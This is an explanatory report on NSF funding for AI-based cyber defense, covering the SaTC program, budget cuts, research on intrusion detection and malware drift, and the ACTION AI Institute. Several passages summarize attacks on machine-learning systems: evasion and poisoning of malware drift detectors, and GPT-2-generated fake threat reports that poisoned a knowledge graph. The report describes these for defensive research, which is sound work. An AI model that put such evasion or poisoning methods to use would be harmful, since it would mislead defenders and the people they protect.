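# NSF funding for AI-based cyber defense: the SaTC program and the ACTION AI Institute

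## How does NSF pay for research on AI-based cyber defense?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds basic research, most of it at universities. Congress founded it in 1950 and gave it $8.75 billion for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. Researchers submit proposals, outside experts review them, and NSF staff choose which ones to fund. NSF has eight directorates, each covering different fields. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) is the main funder of cybersecurity research within the agency.

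Part of that research uses AI, mostly machine learning, to protect computers and networks. Intrusion detection means finding signs of an attacker in network traffic or computer activity logs. Malware analysis means working out whether a program is malicious, what it does and which malware family it belongs to. Automated defense covers software that acts on such findings with little or no human help, for instance by disconnecting an infected machine from the network or repairing a flaw. Machine learning suits detection and malware analysis because both are largely sorting problems, and a model trained on harmless and hostile examples can tell new cases apart. Automated defense is harder because the software must also choose an action, and the wrong one can take a working system offline.

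NSF funds AI-based cyber defense mostly through small grants from its cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), and related programs in its computing directorate, CISE. It has no separate budget for the topic. The largest single commitment, $20 million over five years for the ACTION Institute led by UC Santa Barbara, came from a different NSF program that funds AI centers.

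### SaTC's origin and scale

SaTC began in the early 2010s. After the program's first ten years, NSF asked universities, companies and others for ideas about its future, and said it had funded nearly 3,000 research projects with about $1 billion. The average is roughly $330,000 per project, though project sizes vary widely. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, called SaTC "one of NSF's largest research programs" when NSF announced a $25.4 million round of funding that included center-scale projects.

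The ordinary rounds of new awards were larger in total but split into much smaller grants. One round, covered in CyberScoop's *National Science Foundation invests $74.5 million into cybersecurity research*, consisted of 214 awards, and NSF named intrusion detection among the areas funded. The 2018 round came to $78.2 million for 225 projects in 32 states, according to Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018). The list of topics that year included artificial intelligence but gave no separate amount for it. The biggest grant of the round, $9.98 million, went to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning at Penn State, which studies the security of machine-learning systems themselves. That grant belongs in a 2018 total for "AI and cybersecurity," but most of it doesn't belong in a total for AI-based defense, and the same problem affects every later figure.

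SaTC also used to have a prominent line in NSF's budget request to Congress. In the fiscal year 2017 chapter on the program, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, NSF asked for $149.75 million, an increase of $20 million. In the next year's chapter, which had the same title, it asked for $113.75 million, a cut of about 12%. These sums covered SaTC spending across several directorates, which is probably why they are well above the value of the new awards in any one round.

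### The current solicitation

NSF invites proposals through solicitations, which set their topics, size limits and rules. NSF (2024) posted the current SaTC solicitation, NSF 25-515, on December 6, 2024, and renamed the program Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0).

Through its *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* program, NSF expects to spend $60 million a year, if funds are available, on about 75 awards, 60 for research and 15 for education. A research project may cost up to $1.2 million total and run for up to four years. An education project may ordinarily cost up to $500,000 over three years. "Seedling" projects, on special topics that NSF announces separately, may cost up to $300,000 over two years.

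Divided evenly, the funding comes to $800,000 per award. A team funded at the research ceiling receives $300,000 a year, about twice the median NSF research grant. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) estimates that median at $154,200 a year for 2025. Funding at the ceiling is enough for a few professors and their graduate students but far too little for a center. Penn State's $9.98 million award would exceed the current cap.

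Universities and non-profit research organizations in the United States may apply. People whose main job is at a company may not lead a project or serve among its senior staff. One person may take part in at most two research proposals in any twelve months. NSF accepts proposals at any time but sets two target dates a year, in late September and late January. A team that misses one may miss the review panel.

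For the subject of AI-based defense, the important part is the list of topics. NSF names five broad ones: computing and communication systems, foundations, human aspects, information ecosystems, and "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence". It describes the last of these as concerned with the "bidirectional role of AI", meaning that AI can erode trust in computer systems and can also strengthen it. The examples that follow are a mixed lot:

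- attacks on AI systems themselves, including adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker crafts inputs that make a model err;
- attackers' use of AI against people, information and systems;
- responsible use of AI to predict, detect and respond to attacks;
- machine learning that preserves the privacy of the data it learns from.

Only the third is AI-based defense in the ordinary sense. A team training a model to spot intruders and one protecting a face-recognition model from doctored photographs would both apply under this heading.

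The heading also doesn't cover all defensive work. NSF puts malware and digital forensics under computing and communication systems, so a proposal for a malware classifier could reasonably go there, and the agency tells applicants not to treat the topics as mutually exclusive. NSF sets no budget for any of the five topics. The $60 million is therefore a very loose upper limit on what NSF plans to spend each year through SaTC 2.0 on new projects in AI-based defense. No published count separates projects that use AI for defense from those that study attacks on AI. NSF now requires keywords on research proposals, so it could presumably produce such a count.

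### Two rules that shape the research

First, NSF rules out SaTC proposals that deal "primarily" with inventing, building or using means of attack, especially where the work could harm existing infrastructure or conflict with legal, ethical or diplomatic concerns. A project can still include attacks if they are not its main purpose. Security researchers routinely build attacks to test defenses, and NSF's own topic list includes attacks on AI systems. Every research proposal must describe the specific risk or attacker it addresses and discuss countermeasures where relevant. The rule is awkward for automated work on software flaws, because finding a flaw is the first step toward both exploiting and repairing it. In practice, the rule pushes applicants to carry such work through to the repair, or at least to present it that way.

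NSF also prefers proposals whose principles hold across different settings and against strong attackers who adapt. It ranks these above solutions tied to a single platform. This standard is hard for machine-learning detectors to meet, since a model can do very well on the network or malware collection that supplied its training data and poorly elsewhere.

Earlier SaTC solicitations had a designation called Transition to Practice, for moving research results into working use, but NSF removed it from the current one. An optional Transition to Education plan roughly replaced it, allowing a research team to spend up to $50,000 of its budget on turning results into teaching materials. NSF suggests that teams that want to put a tool into operation look to its Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). The only TIP program it names as an example concerns privacy-preserving data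 sharing, which is of little use to a team with a working intrusion detector.

Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, an analysis of NSF's accounts, found that TIP's budget rose from $618 million in fiscal year 2024 to $901 million in 2026, while the six older research directorates, including CISE, together lost $860 million. But by Widder's figures, 41% of TIP's 2025 budget went to small businesses, as required by law. A university group that has finished a SaTC grant and wants to test its software with a real security team has to find and apply to a new program, and perhaps start a company.

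### Other CISE programs

NSF funds some related work outside SaTC. If security is a small part of a project and the main contribution would count as ordinary computer science, NSF directs the team to CISE's core programs, now called Future Computing Research, or Future CoRe. It does the same for work on reliability that doesn't involve an attacker. According to NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, the core programs cover "all aspects of computing, communications, and information science and engineering", with separate programs for algorithms, communications, computer systems, computing education and cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment), among others. A new learning method that uses intrusion detection only as a test case would belong there.

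The narrower Cybersecurity Innovation for Cyberinfrastructure (CICI) program pays for work on protecting research cyberinfrastructure, meaning the computing centers, networks and data stores that scientists use. A project solely about defending a university supercomputer would go to CICI rather than SaTC, which funds work on defending networks in general.

NSF also gives Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) awards, for which it chooses the person as much as the project. They give early-career faculty stable funding for long enough to establish themselves as researchers and teachers. The program runs across the whole agency, and NSF requested $150 million for it for fiscal year 2027. A young professor who works on malware analysis may hold both a CAREER award and a SaTC grant for related work. Papers that come out of both usually list both, so it is hard to work out how much money supported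 a given result.

### How secure the money is

NSF 25-515 is still open, according to the official listing, which NSF last updated on October 5, 2026. The listing gives $60 million in expected funding and a next target date of January 25, 2027. NSF has not announced a successor. Its *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists twelve new opportunities, and the only one from CISE is Expeditions in Computing, a program for ambitious research agendas across computing.

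In July 2025, NSF paused education proposals to SaTC but kept the rest of the program active. Education accounted for 15 of the 75 awards that NSF had planned under the solicitation. NSF now directs education applicants to its computing education program and to CyberAI Scholarship for Service, which funds both new teaching in AI and cybersecurity and students who commit to government jobs in those fields.

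NSF announced an agency-wide restructuring in December 2025. In a letter to computing researchers soon afterwards, NSF (2026) said it had replaced CISE's divisions with thematic sections, such as "Computing and AI Foundations" and "Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems", alongside an office for cyberinfrastructure. The letter's signatories, Ellen Zegura and Irina Dolinskaya, assured researchers that they would find familiar programs "in their logical location" but did not say where SaTC would be. They also announced that program officers, the NSF staff who run the competitions, now have more freedom to decide how many outside reviews a proposal needs. This could speed up decisions, but it also gives more weight to each officer's judgment.

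NSF's total budget is the larger uncertainty. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress then decides how much to provide. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $3.90 billion for NSF, and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, less than 1% below the agency's 2025 plan. For 2027 the administration requested $3.96 billion. The figures below come from NSF's 2027 request.

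| | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, discretionary funding | $8,826 million | $3,963 million | −55% |
| CISE | $933 million | $346 million | −63% |
| AI research across all of NSF | $965 million | $655 million | −32% |
| New research grants | 5,800 | 2,100 | −64% |
| Share of research proposals funded | 18% | 7% | |

AI would lose less than computing as a whole, so a security project with a strong AI component might fare better than one without. The effect on SaTC itself is hard to estimate from the request. The program is still in the list of NSF-wide investments at the front of the document, as it was in the 2026 request, but it has no chapter in the 2027 table of contents and no line in the summary table of priority research topics. The administration also proposed closing the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, one of the four that take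 part in SaTC.

Congress refused to make the 2026 cut, but NSF still did not award grants at the usual rate. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget; Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes the report. An earlier article, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), draws on reporting in *Nature* and describes $1 billion held in a central account that the core grant programs could not use. It cites an unnamed NSF employee who said most of that money was meant for a program of grand research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Some of the money may thus return to AI research, though not through SaTC.

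A change in how NSF pays for grants has further reduced the number of new ones. NSF used to pay many multi-year grants in yearly installments, but staff told *Nature* that in most cases they must now commit the full sum at the start. A four-year SaTC grant of $1.2 million, paid in equal installments, would use $300,000 of the first year's budget. Under the new practice it uses all $1.2 million, so NSF can start only a quarter as many such projects with the same budget. Later budgets should have more money for new grants because less will be committed to old ones. An NSF spokesperson defended the general direction, saying that the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards.

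The most specific count for CISE comes from the Association of American Universities. Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, reported that CISE had made 474 new grants in fiscal year 2026 by July 5, 2026, 43% fewer than the average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. The association's analyst Graham Andrews took the numbers from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal research grants. NSF as a whole had made 2,179 grants by that date, 63% fewer than its average of 5,865.

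NSF makes many of its awards in late summer, so a count from early July may exaggerate the full-year shortfall. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports, using Grant Witness's data, that NSF had made about 6,200 grants by mid-September, compared with 8,600 a year before and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The gap had narrowed but was still very large. Nobody has published a comparable count for SaTC alone. NSF may still be able to spend the remaining money, since it has two years to spend its research funds, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). The delay still hurts applicants, and one university official told the association that successful NSF proposals from that campus now waited an average of 395 days for their award.

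Congress had also told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, but Widder found that all six of the older research directorates were below that floor in 2026. The instruction was in a report accompanying the spending bill, and such reports do not usually bind an agency as the bill does.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, and the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 on May 13 to approve $7 billion for NSF, a 20% cut according to O'Toole (2026), *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. The Senate committee published its draft, which has a modest increase, only on November 12 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Both proposals are far above the administration's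 figure, but they are more than $1.75 billion apart. Negotiators are still working on the amounts and, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026), on language that would make it harder for the administration to delay or redirect the money once Congress has granted it.

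## What do the grants study in intrusion detection and malware analysis?

Most of the grants described here study problems that arise when machine-learning detectors are used outside the laboratory. On a real network, attacks are very rare, attackers keep changing their methods, and few records are reliably labeled as harmless or hostile.

### How a learned detector works

Older detection tools rely on rules that people write by hand, while a learned detector works out its own from examples. Building and running one takes six steps:

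1. The team collects records, such as logs of network connections or a set of program files.
2. It turns each record into features, which are numbers that a model can compare. For a network connection these might include its duration and the amount of data sent.
3. It trains a model on the features, so that the model can give any new record a score for how suspicious it is.
4. It sets a threshold for the score. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless activity.
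5. The detector scores new records as they arrive and raises an alert for each one above the threshold.
6. A human analyst investigates the alert, usually by checking other logs, and decides whether to act.

The type of detector depends on its training data. A classifier learns from labeled examples of harmless and hostile activity. It recognizes attacks similar to those examples, but it may misclassify a new kind of attack with high confidence. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and flags anything that departs from it. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it will also flag a new backup system or an employee logging in from abroad.

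### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching every malicious event, which would add only one true alert.

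| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

To make half the alerts real, the detector has to flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 harmless events.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the problem at a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's network. This one protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Its alerts came from hand-written rules, but a learned detector there would process the same traffic. Nine NSF grants, including ACTION's, helped pay for the study.

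Between December 2020 and July 2022 the center received 14.4 million network alerts, about 25,000 a day. Only 1,114, roughly 0.01%, came from successful attacks. There were three such attacks, and one of them accounted for 1,101 of the alerts. Another 27% came from failed attacks, mostly outsiders scanning the network for weak points. At least 49% were "benign triggers", meaning the rule worked correctly but the activity had an acceptable explanation. Outside testers hired to probe the network caused 2.7 million of these. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

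The 0.01% figure therefore depends on a strict definition of a real alert. If failed attacks count, more than a quarter of the alerts were real, though most of those needed no action. The 21 security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a similar situation, attributing most of their false alarms to legitimate behavior that had correctly triggered an alarm.

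The Illinois center's network alerts also missed four of the 11 attacks that succeeded between 2018 and 2022, which users or other outside parties found instead. In the break-in that produced 1,101 alerts, the attacker entered through a database account with no password, and the alerts began only when the attacker used the captured server to scan other machines. An analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after the break-in, but an attacker who set off fewer alerts might have stayed much longer.

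Yang, Chen and colleagues found that on the day of each of the three successful attacks, the victim machine showed an unusually rare combination of alerts. A detector could use this signal to decide which machines an analyst should examine first, but three attacks are too few to show how often it would work.

### Better test data

Security teams seldom share their logs, so researchers mostly train and test detectors on public datasets made by staging attacks on a controlled network. Yang, Chen and colleagues object that attacks make up far too large a share of such data. They also object to the usual labels, "benign" and "attack", because neither suits a failed attack. Labeling it "attack" trains the model to raise more unneeded alerts, while labeling it "benign" trains the model to treat hostile behavior as normal. They recommend separate labels for failed and successful attacks, and tests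 in which as few as 0.01% of the examples are positive.

Phuong Cao and Ravishankar Iyer, who co-wrote the study, now lead an NSF project to provide more realistic data. Award 2530738 comes from CICI, the program for protecting research computing, rather than from SaTC. NSF lists it at up to $600,000 through July 2028. According to NCSA's *AICyberLake*, the project gathers attack data from the DeltaAI supercomputer and other supercomputing centers. Approved research teams are to receive a live, anonymized stream of attack attempts for testing their AI agents. A live stream has an advantage over a fixed dataset because no model can have trained on attacks that have not happened yet.

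NCSA planned to open the stream in the second half of 2026 and had listed no publications from the project by December 2025. The data contains many attack attempts but few successful attacks, so a detector that spots attempts well may still miss the attacks that succeed. The project also collects incident reports, which could help researchers tell successful attacks from failed ones if NCSA links the reports to the stream. The data will come from research networks, where outsiders routinely connect from all over the world, so a detector that works well there may not work as well at a company with a strict firewall.

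Under award 2530965, Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) is trying to lower the cost of labeling network traffic. Its researchers will fine-tune openly available language models to label traffic from AmLight, a research network that VCU says Florida International University operates. According to NSF's abstract, several models will check one another's labels and people will verify the results before the team releases the data in batches. The human check is important because the models may all overlook the same kind of attack. If people don't catch the error, the released data will mark the attack as harmless, and a detector that also misses it will be scored as correct.

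### Malware that changes over time

Even a detector trained on good data becomes outdated. Concept drift is a change over time in a model's input data that makes what the model learned in training less accurate. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes data drift, in which familiar behaviors become more or less common. In concept drift, the behaviors themselves change, so a model can make errors even when the traffic looks much as it did before.

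The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but someone must first notice the drift and label new samples. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that picks out the samples that most need human review, focusing on malware from families absent from the training data. A classifier's confidence is a poor guide in such cases because the classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the families it knows. A program from a new family can get a high score for a known family that it fits badly if it fits the others even worse.

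CADE instead measures how far a sample lies from every known family. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each sample into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Training also pulls samples from the same family together in the compressed space and pushes different families apart, so each family forms a cluster with a center.

For each family *i*, CADE finds the median distance *m* between the center and the family's training samples. It then measures how much those distances typically vary, as 1.4826 times the median of their absolute differences from *m*. A new sample at distance *d* from the center receives the score

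A(i) = |d − m| / (typical variation in family i).

If a sample's lowest score across all families exceeds 3.5, CADE marks it as drifting. Dividing by the variation gives a loosely grouped family a wider boundary than a tight one. CADE then ranks the drifting samples by their distance from the nearest center, so analysts can start with the most unusual ones.

The main malware test used 3,317 Android samples from eight families. The researchers left out one family at a time during training and checked whether CADE could detect it later. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged samples that were new) with recall (the share of new samples that were flagged). CADE averaged 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier drift detector, and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder.

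CADE also scored 0.96 on network intrusions, but that test shows less about real use. The researchers took their data from a public collection of staged attacks, and about half of the 130,702 connections they used were hostile. Precision would probably fall sharply on a network where attacks are a tiny fraction of traffic. Three years later, Limin Yang and Gang Wang, who had both worked on CADE, helped write the Illinois study, which criticized this kind of dataset.

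The strongest evidence comes from 20,613 Windows malware samples in 395 families, supplied by Blue Hexagon, a security company some of whose staff were co-authors. Trained on ten families, CADE detected 153 of 160 new families in the following month's data, with an F1 score of 0.95. With 15 training families the score fell to 0.87, because more variants of known families had changed so much that they looked newer than the new malware. Flagging these variants counts as an error in the test, but an analyst might well want to see them.

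In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether finding drift could help improve a detector. They trained a classifier on one collection of Android apps and tried it on a slightly newer one, where its F1 score was 0.70. After they added 100 labeled samples chosen by CADE and retrained it, the score rose to 0.91. Using 100 samples chosen by Transcend instead raised it only to 0.71.

CADE also tries to explain what makes a sample new by finding the features that, if changed, would bring it closest to a known family. For one Android sample, it selected 42 features out of more than 1,000. Many concerned text messages, which fitted the malware's known trick of signing victims up for paid messaging services. The method was much less effective on network traffic, where changing the selected features moved only 1.4% of the drifting connections back inside a known group, compared with 98%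 of the Android samples.

CADE lists support from two NSF grants, 2030521 and 1717028, and an Amazon research award. Award 2030521 is a CAREER grant to Wang for work on phishing. *Machine Learning Assisted Crowdsourcing for Phishing Defense* (2022), an entry in CPS-VO, an online archive for security researchers, links the award to that year's SaTC investigators' meeting. CADE is not directly about phishing, so a search of grant titles for malware research would miss this award.

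Later researchers extended the approach. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) describes a system that also learns by comparing samples, but repeatedly selects new ones for analysts to label and then retrains. Compared with the best earlier method, it cut the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false-alarm rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. Researchers are still working on systems that adapt to new malware with few labels, including one for Windows cited in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026).

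A small SaTC grant for a new investigator, award 2549995 to Lingwei Chen at Rochester Institute of Technology, also deals with labels. The NSF abstract, *Towards Data-effective and Cost-efficient Security Attack Detections*, describes a plan to train detectors from limited or unbalanced attack samples. The plan includes adapting a model already trained for another purpose and having the model assign provisional labels to unlabeled data. The award runs until February 2027.

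### Attackers who adapt to the detector

CADE leaves deliberate evasion to future work and assumes that nobody has tampered with the training labels. Evasion means altering a malicious file so that the detector misses it but the malware still works. For example, an attacker can add unused space to the end of a Windows program, which changes the features the detector uses but not what the program does. In poisoning, the attacker plants samples in the data the defender will train on next.

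*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests both attacks on systems that pair a malware classifier with either CADE or Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend. The attacker has to make the classifier classify the file as harmless and keep the drift detector from ranking it among the strange samples that a human will inspect (500 in most of the experiments).

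The researchers assumed the attacker knew only 10% of the original training data. For the Windows files, the attacker could alter just 17 of 2,381 features, since other changes might break the program. They found that some attacks that fool the classifier work poorly against the drift detector. Using the two together can therefore make evasion harder, although that is not CADE's purpose. CADE is not a general defense, because an attacker who knows about the drift detector can target it directly.

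### Threat reports and automated investigation

Several projects try to give detectors some of analysts' background knowledge. Security companies and researchers publish reports on new attacks, and software can turn the reports into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "this group uses this program." A detector or an analyst can then search the graph for connections.

Researchers funded by award 2025685 built such graphs in the early 2020s. The award is probably part of a SaTC education project on AI-assisted malware analysis. CPS-VO's *Intrusion Detection* lists that project under a nearby number, 2025682, as collaborative research, which NSF usually funds through several linked awards. The papers NSF lists under 2025685 include a tutorial on the same subject.

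In one of those papers, the researchers ran malware samples, recorded their behavior and combined the records with facts from written reports. In another, they added public medical data to a graph of flaws in medical devices, which improved a standard measure of search quality by 31%. In a third, they used a graph to guide a program that learned to find malicious files by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The guided program did better than the same kind of program without a graph. That result supports using background knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the method would beat a good conventional detector.

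The same group also showed how to attack the approach. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write fake threat reports and fed them into a knowledge graph, which then gave wrong answers. Professional threat hunters accepted the fakes as readily as real reports. Current language models write far better than GPT-2, so the problem has presumably worsened. A system that reads public reports automatically needs a way to check who wrote them.

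A newer project uses language models to read threat reports. Peng Gao of Virginia Tech holds award 2442171, a five-year CAREER grant that Virginia Tech (2025) puts at $625,000. According to NSF's abstract, Gao's team will first use the models to build a knowledge graph from the reports, then connect the graph to a detector that examines records of what happened inside a computer, such as which program opened a file and where it sent the contents. The team hopes the added context will reduce false alarms and help the detector cope better with drift.

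In the last part, the team plans to create a query language for investigating break-ins and an AI agent that writes the queries and helps the analyst trace the attacker's steps. This could save a lot of time. At the Illinois center, investigations of successful attacks since 2016 took an average of 53 days in the 28 cases with usable dates. The award runs until September 2030 and has apparently produced no published results yet.

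The best available evidence for the plan comes from an earlier tool that NSF did not fund. In *CTINexus*, Cheng, Bajaber and colleagues (2024) tested a system from Gao's group on 150 threat reports from ten sources. The system shows a language model a few similar reports with correct answers, asks it to extract linked facts from a new report, and then merges different names for the same thing. Its F1 score for extracting facts was about 88%, some 25 points higher than a previous system's. If precision and recall were similar, roughly one extracted fact in eight was wrong and the system missed about as many. The models in the study, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

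The authors credit the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (CCI), a Virginia state program, for support. CCI's *Knowledge-Enhanced Threat Detection With Large Language Models* shows that the initiative also paid for early work on the detection method Gao is now developing with NSF funding. Virginia Tech reported in 2025 that companies were testing the graph-building tool.

Researchers at Duke University are studying how organizations could investigate suspicious activity together, under a $599,766 SaTC grant (award 2425891). Organizations now mostly share signs of attacks that somebody has already identified, such as a known malicious address. NSF's record of the grant describes a system that would let an organization automatically ask others whether they have seen the same unusual activity. Because the question might reveal a weakness and the answer might reveal private data, the team is designing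 cryptographic methods to limit what each side learns. NSF's abstract also includes work on giving organizations incentives to answer and on choosing which partners to ask first.

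## What is the ACTION Institute, and how does it relate to SaTC?

The grants described so far each deal with one part of defense, such as noticing drift or reading threat reports. The AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION) is a research center that aims to cover all of it, from finding weaknesses before an attack to repairing the damage afterwards. It studies security agents, which are AI systems that observe, plan and act on security tasks with some independence from human operators. NSF funds ACTION through its National AI Research Institutes program, not through SaTC.

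### The award

NSF announced ACTION on May 4, 2023, as one of seven new AI institutes that would share $140 million. The $20 million award (IIS-2229876) runs from June 1, 2023, to May 31, 2028. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and IBM are paying part of the cost, but NSF did not say in its announcement how much each is paying.

Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist at UC Santa Barbara, directs the institute. UCSB ECE's *Hespanha* (2023) lists three other leaders there: Christopher Kruegel, who has long worked with Vigna on intrusion detection and malware; Ambuj Singh, who studies machine learning on networks and teamwork between people and AI; and João Hespanha, who specializes in control systems and game theory. Dongyan Xu of Purdue leads the security research, according to Purdue University's *NSF funds institute to research AI-powered cybersecurity*.

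The ACTION Institute's website now lists 12 universities. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2023) names 11, so one has apparently joined since. The original members are UC Santa Barbara, Purdue, UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Rutgers, Norfolk State, the universities of Chicago, Virginia and Washington, and two campuses of the University of Illinois. NSF also lists outside collaborators, including Google, Intel, Palo Alto Networks and three national laboratories.

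Some local coverage, such as KCBX's *UCSB awarded $5.3 million to spearhead AI and cybersecurity research*, put the award at $5.3 million. The Office of Congressman Salud Carbajal (2023) used the same figure in a press release that also mentioned a $20 million, five-year project, and did not explain the difference. The smaller sum may be UC Santa Barbara's own share. Georgia Tech's *New $20 Million NSF Award Paves the Way for AI Innovation* put that university's share at $1.5 million. If UC Santa Barbara kept $5.3 million, the other ten original members would receive an average of $1.47 million, close to Georgia Tech's figure. But the $5.3 million could also have been NSF's first payment.

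HigherGov's *AI Institute for Agent-Based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation*, a page of federal award data last updated on August 27, 2024, gives a third figure, $8,278,210, which is the amount NSF had obligated, or formally committed, by then. NSF obligates money for these institutes in stages. HigherGov's *COSMICAI* shows the total for another of them, an astronomy institute in Texas, rising from $3 million to $4.5 million. ACTION's total is about two yearly installments of $4 million. No later total is available, but if NSF has kept to that pace, it has now obligated roughly $16 million.

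The later installments were never certain. UC Santa Barbara's *ACTION Institute Software Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement from that November, said the grant funding the post would expire in April 2026, with a possible extension to April 2028.

### Separate from SaTC, and much larger

The ACTION Institute won the cybersecurity theme of a competition that NSF opened in October 2021 with solicitation NSF 22-502. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021) listed six themes, including "Intelligent Agents for Next-Generation Cybersecurity", for which NSF planned to choose about one institute. DHS and IBM had agreed in advance to help pay for that institute.

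HigherGov's entry for the award lists the AI institutes program as its source and CISE's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems as the office that funded it. The entry does not mention SaTC. It breaks down $4.34 million of the award by federal account, with $3.34 million from NSF's main research account and $1 million from its account for donations, which is probably IBM's contribution. The main research account is too broad to rule out a transfer from SaTC's budget, but there is no sign of one.

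ACTION's leaders had won NSF money for security research before. One grant to Vigna and Kruegel paid for work on software that searches programs for flaws and asks people for help when needed (UCSB Computer Science, *Profs. Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel received a new NSF grant*). Another, worth more than $1 million, funded research on the trust people place in their smartphones (UCSB Computer Science, *Professors Vigna and Kruegel to lead new NSF-funded research on modeling trust*). Both would fit SaTC, but the department did not say which NSF program paid for them.

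ACTION's $20 million is nearly 17 times the maximum SaTC grant. Its $4 million a year is about 7% of the $60 million NSF plans to spend annually through SaTC. SaTC used to fund centers on a smaller scale. Under an archived solicitation, NSF capped the largest projects, called "Frontier" projects, at $10 million over five years.

The funding difference is much smaller for a single campus. Georgia Tech's $1.5 million comes to $300,000 a year over five years, the same annual amount as a SaTC grant at its maximum. The case for a center therefore depends on what the campuses can do together.

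An institute can build and maintain equipment that no single project could afford. In 2025, UC Santa Barbara sought a software engineer who would spend 60% of the job on a shared test network. The budgeted salary of $90,000 to $110,000, before benefits, would take about a third of a maximum SaTC grant's yearly budget. An institute can also connect tools from different laboratories and test whether they work as a system. NSF insisted on this, warning that it would probably reject a cybersecurity plan that read like "many small proposals on disconnected problems". It also required each institute to have a full management team and an outside advisory board.

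Small grants have other advantages. Seventeen SaTC teams would choose 17 problems, and outside experts would review each proposal separately, so one bad idea would waste only a small part of the money, whereas ACTION depends on one team and one plan. Small grants also allow faster changes of direction, because SaTC takes proposals at any time. Full proposals for the institutes were due in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ACTION's plan was meant to last until 2028.

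The two programs also have different research requirements. A SaTC team can propose a better malware detector without advancing AI itself. Under NSF 22-502, a team had to promise advances in AI, and NSF discouraged plans that mainly applied existing methods to security. SaTC also excludes projects that are primarily about attack, while NSF's suggestions for the institute included "active defenses and strategic counterattacks".

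### The research plan

ACTION divides its work into four AI themes and four security tasks. The AI themes are meant to produce a shared set of software tools, which the institute calls an AI stack, for building security agents:

- **Learning and reasoning with domain knowledge.** An agent should combine patterns learned from data with facts and rules supplied by experts, and keep adding to both.
- **Human-agent interaction.** Researchers study how experts can teach agents what they know, and how to divide work between them.
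- **Cooperation among agents under attack.** A group of agents has to keep working when an adversary misleads some of them.
- **Game-theoretic planning.** An agent should choose defenses that hold up against an opponent who reacts to them.

The security tasks are assessing vulnerabilities, detecting intrusions, attributing attacks (working out who is responsible), and response and recovery.

The plan puts unusual weight on logical reasoning. Vigna told Purdue in 2023 that AI was already routinely used for malware analysis, but that "what we don't have are entities that are capable of reasoning". He told KCBX that working out why something is happening on a network takes more than machine learning or large language models. Language models have become far better at reasoning since then, which weakens this argument for a separate logic-based approach. Explicit rules may still be useful for checking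 a language model's proposed actions before they are carried out on a working system.

Game theory applies because a defender can't watch everything. In the university's account of the launch, *UC Santa Barbara to lead NSF-funded research institute for next-level AI-powered cybersecurity* (Fernandez, 2023), Vigna compared the defender to a soccer goalkeeper who studies the other team and decides where to concentrate.

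A small example, invented here as an illustration and not taken from ACTION's work, shows what the mathematics adds. A defender can watch only one of two servers at a time. Server A is worth 10 to an attacker and server B is worth 5, and an attacker who picks the watched server gains nothing. If the defender watches A with probability *p*, the attacker's expected gain is

- 10(1 − *p*) from attacking A, and
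- 5*p* from attacking B.

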